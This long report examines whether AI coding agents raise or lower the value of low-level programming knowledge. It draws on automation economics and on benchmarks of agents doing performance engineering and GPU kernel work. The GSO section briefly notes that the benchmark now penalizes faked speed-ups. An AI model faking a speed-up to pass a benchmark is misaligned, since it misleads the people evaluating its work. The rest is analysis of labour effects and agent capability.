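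Rai compares the change to the earlier move from systems programming, which is writing software close to the machine, to languages such as Java. A minority of programmers stayed in systems programming, mainly to write very efficient programs, and Rai expects AI to divide programmers in the same way. Rai thinks work where hardware meets software will stay manual for longer, because it often proceeds by trial and error and is hard to describe to a model, but that it too will move toward AI. If Rai is right, hardware knowledge will keep its value for a minority of programmers and matter less to the rest, which is closer to the opposing view than the post's title suggests.

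The best reply to Ng is that a developer can ask the model "What tradeoffs does this design make, and what are the alternatives?" without knowing about any particular tradeoff. Colleen Fabisevich, who could not code, found the error in her retirement calculator by asking a question of this kind.

After asking, the developer still has to choose. Jeremy Osborn writes in *AI Didn't Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult* that the hard part used to be recall ("How do I write this?") and is now judgment ("Does this actually make sense?"). For the shop, that judgment depends on how many people buy at once and how bad it would be to disappoint a customer, and the owner may know this better than any programmer. Ng's argument is therefore strong for knowledge that a developer needs in order to think of the question, and weaker for knowledge that a good answer can supply.

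### Programming as holding a theory

Peter Naur, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. He called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

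Naur's main evidence is the story of a compiler that passed between groups of programmers. Group A wrote the compiler, which worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer, so group A gave them the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure, overlooking facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

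Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and that a new team would usually do better to start again.

James Phoenix applies this to agents in *The Coder is Obsolete. The Programmer is Not*. Agents do not know which proposals a team rejected or what people said at the whiteboard. They can hold only some of a large program's history in their context, and they do not take a lasting part in the conversations that keep a theory alive. So they may treat each request as new and pile up inconsistent solutions. Workshop slides from Essence of Software cite a 2026 benchmark, SlopCodeBench, in which code became less evenly divided among its functions with each change an agent made. Naur described the same kind of decay in group B's compiler, but human programmers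 caused it, so decay alone does not show that agents are worse.

Agents weaken Naur's argument considerably, because a new developer can have one read the whole program and explain how its parts fit together. In Naur's story, the facilities that group B overlooked were in the documentation, so an agent that had read all of it might have caught the mistake. Agents also make it easier to start again, as Naur recommended. They are less good at explaining reasons that nobody wrote down, though teams could now keep the agents' session records, which may preserve more of the reasoning than people usually write down.

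A commentary on Naur's *Programming as Theory Building*, published under the same title, grants that explanations save a learner a lot of time. It compares learning a program to learning to snowboard, which a person can read about first but must practice to learn. A developer who only has to approve a small change may need no more than the explanation, but one who must decide how the system should develop over several years probably needs the theory.

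Naur's theory connects a program to the world it serves. Hardware is only a small part of that theory, but it sometimes explains why a piece of the program "is what it is." For example, the AI model in Sanders's web service can handle only one call at a time, and a developer who does not know this might try to improve the service by giving every request its own thread. Phoenix makes a similar point about languages and frameworks, whose constraints are often part of the theory.

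### Design fundamentals and hardware knowledge

Many people who say that AI makes fundamentals matter more are not talking about hardware. Ng divides the fundamentals into five areas: building complete applications, managing data, designing architectures, making systems secure and reliable, and running them for real users. None of these is about processors or operating systems. He lists caching next to page rendering, so he probably means keeping copies of pages or results, not the L1 and L2 caches in a processor. He also thinks memorized syntax is becoming obsolete.

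LeadDev's *The AI coding boom is making fundamentals matter again* (2026) cites an industry survey on which skills AI would put most in demand over the next three years. Critical thinking came first (18%), followed by architectural design (15%), domain expertise (12%), and systems thinking and communication (11% each). When Hywel Carver, founder of the training company Skiller Whale, told LeadDev that "we need less low-level knowledge", he meant the ability to write code perfectly, line by line, so his remark is not evidence about hardware knowledge.

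Spolsky made a similar distinction in a follow-up essay, *Lord Palmerston on Programming* (2002). He recalled fixing a Windows bug in three minutes, partly because he knew which processor register holds a function's result. The rest of what he needed was knowledge of testing and debugging tools. He added that most programmers by then spent their time calling ready-made functions, and that a superb C++ programmer who did not know those functions had only about a tenth of the knowledge everyday work required.

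Knowledge of the business and knowledge of the hardware help solve different problems. A developer who understands a shop's stock problem may never have heard of a cache line. They could produce a well-designed system that slows down with every added thread because of false sharing, and nothing in the design would reveal the cause.

Some people who hold this view mean knowledge of hardware. Jim Ledin, an engineer with thirty years of work on embedded systems, electric vehicles and security testing, traces his view to a drawing program on a Commodore 64 home computer. The program was so slow that he could watch a line advance one pixel at a time. After he rewrote its inner loops in assembly, the line crossed the screen faster than he could see. Deep Engineering's *Jim Ledin on Modern Computer Architecture and the AI Infrastructure Layer* uses the story to argue that AI systems make understanding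 hardware more important than ever.

SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives an economic reason to think low-level knowledge is gaining value. Its blog cites a projection that data centers will use over 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Japan uses, and estimates that the next advance in AI needs hardware and software about a hundred times more efficient. Engineers cannot achieve this within a single layer, so the layers that hide hardware from programmers may have to change. Saving 1% of that electricity would save about 10 terawatt-hours a year, which would pay for a great deal of expertise. This argument does not depend on what AI agents can do, but it applies only to the few developers who build and tune software for very large numbers of machines.

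## The view that the effect depends on which tasks are automated

Economists who study automation mostly take this view. They split a job into tasks and ask which ones a machine takes over and who can do the rest. They also ask how much more of the product people buy once it gets cheaper. On this view, low-level knowledge can lose value in one job and gain it in another, even if the developers in both jobs use the same agent.

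### A job as a bundle of tasks

A developer's job might include agreeing with a customer on what the software should do, writing code, reviewing colleagues' changes, working out why a service is slow, and claiming travel expenses. Low-level knowledge helps with only some of these tasks. An agent that writes GPU kernels substitutes for the skill of writing them, but it may complement the skill of judging whether a kernel is correct, since a person with that skill can now check many more kernels.

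The MIT economist David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage that the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, that productivity gains in some tasks "almost necessarily increase the economic value of the remaining tasks." His argument concerns how much the remaining tasks contribute. Employers' pay for those tasks also depends on how many people can do them, which Autor later studied with Neil Thompson, also of MIT.

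### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) start with two office jobs that computers changed, accounting clerk and inventory clerk. Both involved a lot of routine work done by fixed rules. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from the accounting clerks and left them with problems that need training to solve. They also took over the more skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, such as checking prices, which left those clerks with counting, stocking and weighing.

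| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Automating a job's easy tasks tends to raise inflation-adjusted pay and cut employment, because fewer people qualify for the work that is left. Automating its expert tasks tends to do the opposite.

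Their model has three main assumptions. Tasks are ranked by the expertise they require, and a person can do every task up to their own level but none above it. A worker must do all the tasks in the job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can be hired. Machines take over the tasks that require the least expertise first.

On this view, pay in a job rises while machines take over its easier tasks, because each worker produces more and the job still requires someone who can do the hardest one. Once machines can do the hardest task too, anyone can do what remains, so pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work and more people enter the job. Rising pay would therefore not show that a skill is safe from automation. A developer whose rarest skill is tuning code for the processor's caches could see pay rise for years as agents take over easier work, then fall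 abruptly when agents learn to tune.

Autor and Thompson say that machines could also automate tasks in a different order. Much low-level knowledge is hard for people to learn but is written down and easy to test, so agents might reach the sixth rung before the third.

To test the model, they compared US government descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored the expertise of each task by its vocabulary, on the theory that specialists use words that are rare and confined to one field, such as "conduit". When an occupation's tasks became one standard deviation more expert, its wages rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. For scale, the gap between proofreaders and electricians is about 1.3 standard deviations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment.

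The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher wages and about 14% higher employment. An agent that only removed tasks from developers' jobs would therefore push pay down by reducing the number of tasks, even if it also pushed pay up by leaving the harder ones.

Autor and Thompson also looked at routine tasks alone, which made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared. Wages fell where routine tasks had been the expert part of a job and rose where they had been the easy part. The matching result for employment appeared only after they dropped four occupations whose workforce had collapsed, among them telephone operators. These occupations did not fit their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do.

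The vocabulary score is crude. It ranks dental assistants well above computer scientists, and it underrates executives because their job descriptions are vague. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after controlling for occupation type and number of tasks. The evidence supports the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict the pay of one kind of developer.

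Autor and Thompson (2026) repeat in *Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay on AI, that the effect depends "not only on how many tasks are automated, but which." For a web developer, diagnosing a slow query or a race condition may be the most expert part of the job. If agents do that and leave the developer to describe pages and check how they look, the developer is in the position of the inventory clerk. An engineer who builds compilers may spend much of the week on fairly routine code. If agents write that code and leave the engineer to decide which rearrangements of a program are safe, the engineer is in the position of the accounting clerk.

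The model assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any longer, and this fits agents badly. It was nearly true when the FORTRAN compiler managed the 704's index registers, because programmers came to rely on the result. If people still have to check an agent's work, and checking a GPU kernel takes much the same knowledge as writing one, the agent has removed hours of work but has not lowered the job's requirements.

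### Output as a product of qualities

The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 that shows why the remaining tasks can matter so much. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Scaffold's *the work that remains* gives the formula as

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where Y is output and each q is the quality of one task, for example the chance that somebody does it correctly. Because the qualities multiply, one failure ruins the whole. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partially works.

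Suppose a feature requires ten tasks and a developer does each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the whole feature works is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developer becomes perfect at the tenth task, the chance rises by 3 percentage points. If a machine does the other nine perfectly, the same improvement raises the chance by 5 points, from 95% to 100%, so skill at the tenth task is more valuable. But if an agent does one of its tasks correctly only half the time and nobody repairs the result, the developer's skill at the tenth task is worth about half as much.

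Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI and add the worker's time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In a simple version, the quality of a task done by hand equals the hours the worker spends on it. A machine does k of the n tasks, each at quality θ, and the worker divides H hours equally among the rest:

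Y = θᵏ × (H ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With four tasks and eight hours, a worker without a machine spends two hours on each, and output is 2⁴, or 16. If the machine's quality is also 2, output rises to about 38 when it takes one task and to 64 when it takes two, entirely because the worker has more time for the other tasks. Automating a third task leaves output at 64. Automating the fourth cuts it back to 16, because the worker no longer contributes to any task, although a firm might accept that to save the wage.

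Gans and Goldfarb find that the gain from automating one task depends on which others are already automated. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, and that workers' income can rise as long as they still do some of the tasks. They criticize the common practice of scoring jobs by their average exposure to AI because it overstates job losses when tasks depend on one another. A developer is not 80% redundant when an agent can do 80% of the tasks, and the other 20% may become the most valuable part of the job.

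### A worked example: writing and checking

An example with invented numbers shows how an expert's advantage can grow and then disappear. A feature takes 8 hours to write, and checking it takes 2 hours for a developer who knows the lower layers and 4 hours for one who does not.

| | Knows the lower layers | Does not | Extra output from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers write and check | 8 + 2 = 10 hours | 8 + 4 = 12 hours | 20% |
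| Agent cuts writing to half an hour | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 hours | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 hours | 80% |
| Agent also cuts checking to half an hour | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour | 0% |

In the first two rows the knowledge saves the same two hours per feature, but its advantage grows because those hours are a larger part of a shorter job. If W is the time to write a feature, and checking takes E hours for the expert and N for the other developer, the expert's output is higher by a proportion of (N − E) ÷ (W + E). Even if writing took no time, the advantage could not exceed 100%, because the expert checks only twice as fast. The second row already shows most of that possible gain, so beyond that point faster writing by agents would add little, and what agents can check would matter much more.

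Agents may not learn to check everything at once. Suppose they can check nine features in ten, but a person still has to check the tenth in full. The expert then needs an average of 1.2 hours per feature and the other developer 1.4, so the expert's advantage is about 17%, close to what it was at the start.

The outcome is different if the other developer cannot check the tenth feature at all. An employer could have one expert check only the difficult features, which takes 0.2 hours per feature against the 1 hour that other developers spend, so one expert could serve five of them. Of the six jobs, only the expert's would still need low-level knowledge, and it would depend on that knowledge completely. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that each worker must do every task in the job. Software teams can divide work this way, which would produce the small market for specialists that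 Dash expects.

Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that as automation improves, the gap between workers can shrink before it grows. This can happen in the example if the expert also writes faster. If the expert writes a feature in 6 hours and the other developer in 10, and checking still takes them 2 and 4 hours, the totals are 8 and 14 hours, so the expert produces 75% more. A weak agent that gets the writing done in 8 hours of a developer's time helps only the slower writer, and the expert's advantage falls to 50%. An agent that cuts the writing to half an hour of a developer's time helps both, and the advantage rises to 80%. A study of early AI tools could therefore correctly find that they help beginners most, and a study of later ones could correctly find the opposite.

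A firm may also give AI a step that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as one chain. In this model, a firm may do so because leaving the step to a person would break the chain.

For instance, a developer might be better than the agent at arranging a program's data in memory. Doing it by hand might take 30 minutes, plus 20 to understand what the agent has already written and 20 to review what it writes afterwards, or 70 in all. Letting the agent continue might take one 20-minute review plus 10 minutes to correct its poorer arrangement, or 30 in all. (These numbers are also invented.) Demirer, Horton and their coauthors find that people use AI more often for a step when AI also does the steps next to it. Low-level work that falls between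 two tasks agents do well is therefore more likely to go to agents than its difficulty suggests.

### A measured bottleneck

The best evidence that something like checking limits output comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools undetected. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. For developers who used all three, commits, the bundles of changes that developers record as they work, rose by as much as 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by 30%.

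| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which could explain some of the rise in commits. To estimate how much, Demirer, Musolff and Yang ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. Buying a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%. Supervised agents alone raised commits by 109%, so the timing of adoption is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

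They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with fresh effort, such as review and coordination. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above one, plenty of either can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25. They also estimate that a 1% rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's by about 0.75%. Together, these estimates imply that, with fresh effort held fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 0.25^(−1/3) − 1, or about 59%.

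That ceiling applies to autocomplete, which was used to estimate the model because it affects only the writing of code. Agents also prepare commits and submit changes for review, and their gains at those stages were larger than the model predicted from the extra code. The bottleneck had moved closer to release. The adoption data end in December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the bottleneck has probably moved further.

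The 30% figure for releases covers only autocomplete and supervised agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did not estimate the effect of the most autonomous agents on releases because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. The figure also comes from the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting a tool. All of the activity took place in public projects, which leaves out most company software.

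The larger uncertainty for low-level knowledge is what causes the human bottleneck. Between writing code and releasing it, people review changes, agree on a design and decide whether the product is worth shipping. The study measures only the combined delay from these steps. If most of it comes from reading code that nobody else understands, the second row of the worked example describes software development today fairly well. But a developer who knows how caches work has little advantage if most of the delay comes from meetings about what to build.

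### How much more software people want

An advantage of 80% is worth little to developers if companies need far fewer of them. In the worked example, the expert's hours per feature fall from 10 to 2.5, a fourfold drop. Suppose competition makes prices fall fourfold too. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of features sold rises by a factor of 4^ε. Each takes a quarter of the hours, so total hours change by a factor of

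4^ε ÷ 4 = 4^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Features sold | Total hours of work | Hours spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | half | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times | unchanged | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 2 times | 8 times |

The last column follows because each feature still needs 2 hours of checking. At an elasticity of 0.5, total work halves, but the checking, which low-level knowledge speeds up, doubles. Companies could therefore lay off developers and compete for experts at the same time. Once agents do the checking too, as in the third row of the worked example, higher demand for software no longer raises demand for low-level knowledge.

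Nobody knows the elasticity for software as a whole, and it probably differs between an internal payroll tool and a phone app. One hint comes from Apple's app store, where the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, judged by the number of ratings, did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. People may not want many more apps, the new ones may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

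Demand also affects how to interpret the decline in accounting clerks. In Autor and Thompson's model, demand is always elastic enough that higher productivity does not shrink an occupation. They concede that the number of clerks may instead have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. If so, the decline is weaker evidence of how many people could qualify for the harder work.

### What the models leave out

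The worked example leaves out the cost of running the agent. Suppose a developer costs $80 an hour and the agent's computing costs $100 per feature. A feature written by the agent then costs $300 with the expert and $460 with the other developer. The other developer's feature costs about 53% more, rather than 80% more, because the computing cost is the same for both. The more expensive agents are to run, the less the difference between developers matters, unless experts also need less computing to get a good result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang include the cost of running and instructing agents in their model but don't estimate it.

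The example also assumes that both developers produce equally good software and differ only in the time they take. A developer who has never heard of false sharing may spend four hours checking a program that has this fault and still approve it. In that case, the formula for hours understates the value of the knowledge. The O-ring formula describes the loss better, since one missed fault can spoil an otherwise correct feature.

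Autor and Thompson leave new tasks out of their model, although their data contain many. About 77% of the tasks added to job descriptions between 1977 and 2018 were abstract, such as analysis and planning, compared with 20% of those removed. Agents have already created new work for developers, including writing specifications and supervising several agents at once. Some of the new work, such as deciding how fast a program should run on a given machine, may require low-level knowledge, but much of it may not, and the model cannot predict which tasks will.

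Their model also fixes the supply of expertise, so workers in it don't learn or give up skills in response to pay. Real workers do, but slowly. If agents raised the pay for low-level knowledge, students would need years to acquire that knowledge, and people who already had it would earn the extra pay in the meantime.

The delay also makes learning risky. Suppose a developer gives up a year's salary to learn performance engineering and then earns 20% more. They would recover the cost in five years, but if agents can do the checking after two, they would recover only 40% of it. If enough people avoid the subject for that reason and agents improve more slowly than expected, the few who learned it could earn much more than 20% extra.

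## How well agents do low-level work

In May 2025, the best agents matched an expert on fewer than 5% of performance optimization tasks from real software. About a year later, the best agents did so on more than 40%.

### The performance engineer's loop

Performance engineering means making correct software run faster or use less memory or hardware. An engineer first runs the program under a profiler, which records how long each part takes, to find the bottleneck, the part that limits the program's speed. The engineer then changes that part, checks that the output is still correct, and measures again.

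Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and one function accounts for 70 of them. Making that function ten times faster cuts the total to 37 seconds. Removing the function's remaining running time entirely would save only 7 more seconds, so the engineer has to profile again and look elsewhere. An engineer who misread the first profile and instead made a 5-second part ten times faster would have saved only 4.5 seconds.

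Agents can easily test and measure, and they can try far more changes in a day than a person can. Finding the bottleneck is harder because it requires working out why the program is slow, and choosing a change requires some idea of what the hardware allows.

### Anthropic's hiring test

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) is the most detailed account of agents catching up with performance engineers. Its author, Tristan Hume, is a lead on the performance optimization team at Anthropic, which was trying to hire such engineers.

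In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and spending much more than before on AI chips, but it had too few engineers to program them well. Hume posted a call for applicants on Twitter and got more promising replies than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks writing a take-home test. Applicants had four hours and could use AI tools, as they would on the job. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

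Hume wanted the test to reward good fundamentals without requiring narrow expertise, so it runs on an imaginary chip, simulated in Python, that resembles the TPUs Google builds for AI. The programmer moves data in and out of a small, fast memory by hand, whereas an ordinary processor fills its own caches. The chip can execute several instructions in each clock cycle if the programmer packs them together, and a single instruction can operate on a group of numbers. The first version also had several cores.

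Applicants received a slow program that follows many paths through a decision tree, one step at a time, and had to rewrite it to finish in fewer cycles. Some enjoyed the problem enough to continue past the four-hour limit, and the strongest of these entries included small compilers that arranged the instructions automatically.

Scores on the test predicted how well people would do the job. One early applicant scored far above the rest, started work in February 2024, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. The compiler was calculating table positions with numbers too large for 32 bits. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree and had little besides the test to recommend them.

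### How the models caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the limit to two hours. The new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code. It remained useful for several months.

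Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score on the second version in under an hour. It then stopped improving its program because it concluded, as most people who take the test do, that memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can move in and out of memory) made a faster program impossible. Some tricks get around this limit, and the model found one after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. After two hours, it had matched the best score anyone had achieved in that time, which was set by a person who relied heavily on Claude 4.

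The hint contained no technique. It only told the model that the apparent limit was not real. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 in a harness that spends much more computing on a problem, where it beat people in two hours and continued to improve. Hume does not say whether those runs included the hint. The published cycle counts (lower is better) are:

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
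| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | An ordinary session, about level with the best two-hour human score |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Extra time helped less and less. Going from 2 hours to 11.5 cut Opus 4.5's cycle count by about 6%. People without a time limit still did better than any model, and the fastest human solution was far ahead of everything in the table, though Hume did not publish its score. Anthropic released the original test publicly and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to apply for a job.

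That human lead has since shrunk and may be gone. In February 2026 a programmer who blogs as sambhavg reported 1,218 cycles in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*. A little later, Yi's *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* described leaving agents to work on the problem with about five short sentences of instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got to 1,347 cycles and stalled. Claude Opus 4.6 took over, quickly reached 1,280 and stalled too. The investment firm Paradigm, which now runs a public leaderboard for the test, reports in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* that Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in a four-hour run from a single prompt.

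Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to repeat. The test has also been public since January, and people have described their solutions online, so newer models may have learned from them. Even so, 999 is well below the 1,218 that drew attention in February. Without the unpublished record, readers cannot tell whether any person is still ahead.

The test suits a machine because much of it is a search. In each cycle, the simulated chip can do up to twelve operations on single numbers, six on groups of eight numbers, two reads from memory and two writes. According to corsix's *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a top solution has to keep nearly the same mix of work going in each of about 1,000 cycles. The choice of instructions and their order therefore affect each other, and the best result comes from searching the enormous number of combinations most effectively.

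### The puzzles that replaced it

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought that people still did vital work alongside AI, so they should be able to stand out in a test that allowed it. Another suggestion was to accept only applicants who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, so they would always be behind the model they were supposed to steer, and their best strategy might have been to watch it work.

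Hume then tried a harder problem from real work, swapping the rows and columns of a table on a TPU. The chip's memory is divided into banks, and the challenge is to avoid reading from the same bank twice at once. Opus 4.5 left the table alone and rearranged the calculation instead, which Hume had not thought of. After Hume ruled out that approach, the model solved the problem as intended when allowed to reason for longer. Hume thinks the training data contained plenty of relevant experience, because engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem.

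The test that finally worked imitates the games of Zachtronics, a studio whose players program small, unusual machines. In one game, a chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers, so players have to store information in other ways, such as in which instruction comes next. Hume wrote puzzles for a similarly limited instruction set and asked for the shortest programs that solve them. Opus 4.5 failed at this, and Hume's colleagues did better. Applicants get no debugging tools and have to decide how much time to spend building their own. Their scores match the quality of their past work well.

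Hume regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job and wonders how long the test will last. The published account covers only Opus 4.5, which several newer models have replaced.

Anthropic still wants more performance engineers. Their work has shifted toward difficult debugging, designing systems, analyzing performance, finding ways to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. These tasks are hard to test in two hours because they need a lot of time or background knowledge. Hume's account should be read with some caution because Hume works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the company also had good reason to want a test on which applicants could still outperform Claude.

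### GSO: matching an expert's speed-up

Hume's account covers a handful of problems. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, collected 102 by searching the history of popular open-source packages for changes that made the software much faster. Seventy of them come from NumPy and pandas, which Python programmers use for arithmetic and data analysis. Many such packages have a Python interface to code written in other languages, and about 60% of the problems require changes to code in lower-level languages such as C.

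The agent gets the package as it was before the expert's change, along with a test program, and has three hours to make that program run faster without altering what the package does. *GSO*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reproduces the instructions, which tell the agent to explore the code, write a script that times the test program, edit the source, rebuild, and time it again. The agent has to find out for itself which parts of the code are slow.

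To succeed, the agent's version must be correct and at least 95% as fast as the expert's. If the original takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, the agent's version must take no more than about 2.1. An agent that cuts the time to 3 seconds has more than tripled the speed but still fails, so agents with low scores may still be useful for this work.

Each task has several timing tests, which raises the problem of how to average them. Suppose a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower. The geometric mean, a common choice, is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which looks like a large gain. GSO uses the harmonic mean,

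S = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

where n is the number of tests and each s is the speed-up on one of them. Here it gives 2 ÷ (0.001 + 10), or about 0.2, so a disaster on one test cannot hide behind a triumph on another.

In the first results, from May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 did best but solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt, and GPT-4o solved none. With ten attempts at each task, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of those that needed only Python and 4% of the rest. Shetty and colleagues also gave o4-mini descriptions of what the expert had done and in which files. It still solved only 5.7% in one attempt, so that model had trouble carrying out the low-level changes as well as thinking of them.

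Teachers of low-level programming would recognize the agents' mistakes. On tasks where the expert had changed C or C++ files, o4-mini changed none about 40% of the time. In one case, it tried to speed up a NumPy function by overriding it with a new Python function, although the slowness was in the underlying C code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the compiler for optimizations that the package already used. It also tried to speed up a text-counting function by running it in parallel, although Python lets only one thread run at a time and starting extra processes takes longer than the counting. On another task, though, o4-mini outdid the expert by changing how the program read image files, so that it loaded only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame.

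Scores then rose quickly. In December 2025 the benchmark's own update, GSO (2025), announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Earlier models had often patched symptoms or stuck with their first idea, while the new ones tried more alternatives and tested them sooner. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists more recent results, each for a single attempt per task:

| Model | Tasks solved |
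|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

With about 100 tasks, a score near 44% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The rise from 4% to over 40% is far too large to be chance. GSO now also publishes scores that penalize faked speed-ups, and it is unclear from the Stanford list which kind it contains. The list also ends before Claude Fable 5, the model that reached 999 cycles on Hume's test.

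### GPU kernels

Two benchmarks from May 2026 appear to disagree about GPUs. The first, *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives language models 1,854 tasks in six programming languages. In each task, the model gets correct but slow code and has to write a faster version. Its score is the time it saves as a percentage of the time an expert's version saves. If the slow code takes 10 seconds, the expert's 2 and the model's 4, the model saves 6 seconds, the expert saves 8, and the model scores 75%. Code that fails to run or gives a wrong answer scores zero.

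Six strong models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced working code for 61% to 82% of the tasks on ordinary processors. On the GPU tasks, which use Nvidia's language CUDA, they succeeded on 2% to 18%. The GPU set has only about 125 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 got 3 right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 23. The models also struggled with plain C, averaging 45% compared with 86% for Python.

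The second benchmark, *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the chip maker AMD and tested three commercial coding agents on 196 GPU tasks. The tasks use HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler does much of the tuning. An agent had up to an hour, and could compile, run and measure its code, then try again. Nearly all of the kernels compiled, and when agents improved an existing kernel, the result was correct more than 95% of the time.

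| Task | Number of tasks | Best mean speed-up | Best geometric mean | Still correct on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | 6.7 times | 3.3 times | 94–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | 2.1 times | 1.3 times | 91–99% |
| Write a HIP kernel from a PyTorch description | 24 | 6.9 times | 4.6 times | 60–90% |

A few very large gains pull up the ordinary mean, so the geometric mean is a better guide to a typical kernel. No agent doubled the speed of more than about a tenth of the Triton kernels, most of which came from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The gains in the last row are large partly because the baseline was PyTorch running one operation at a time, which is slow.

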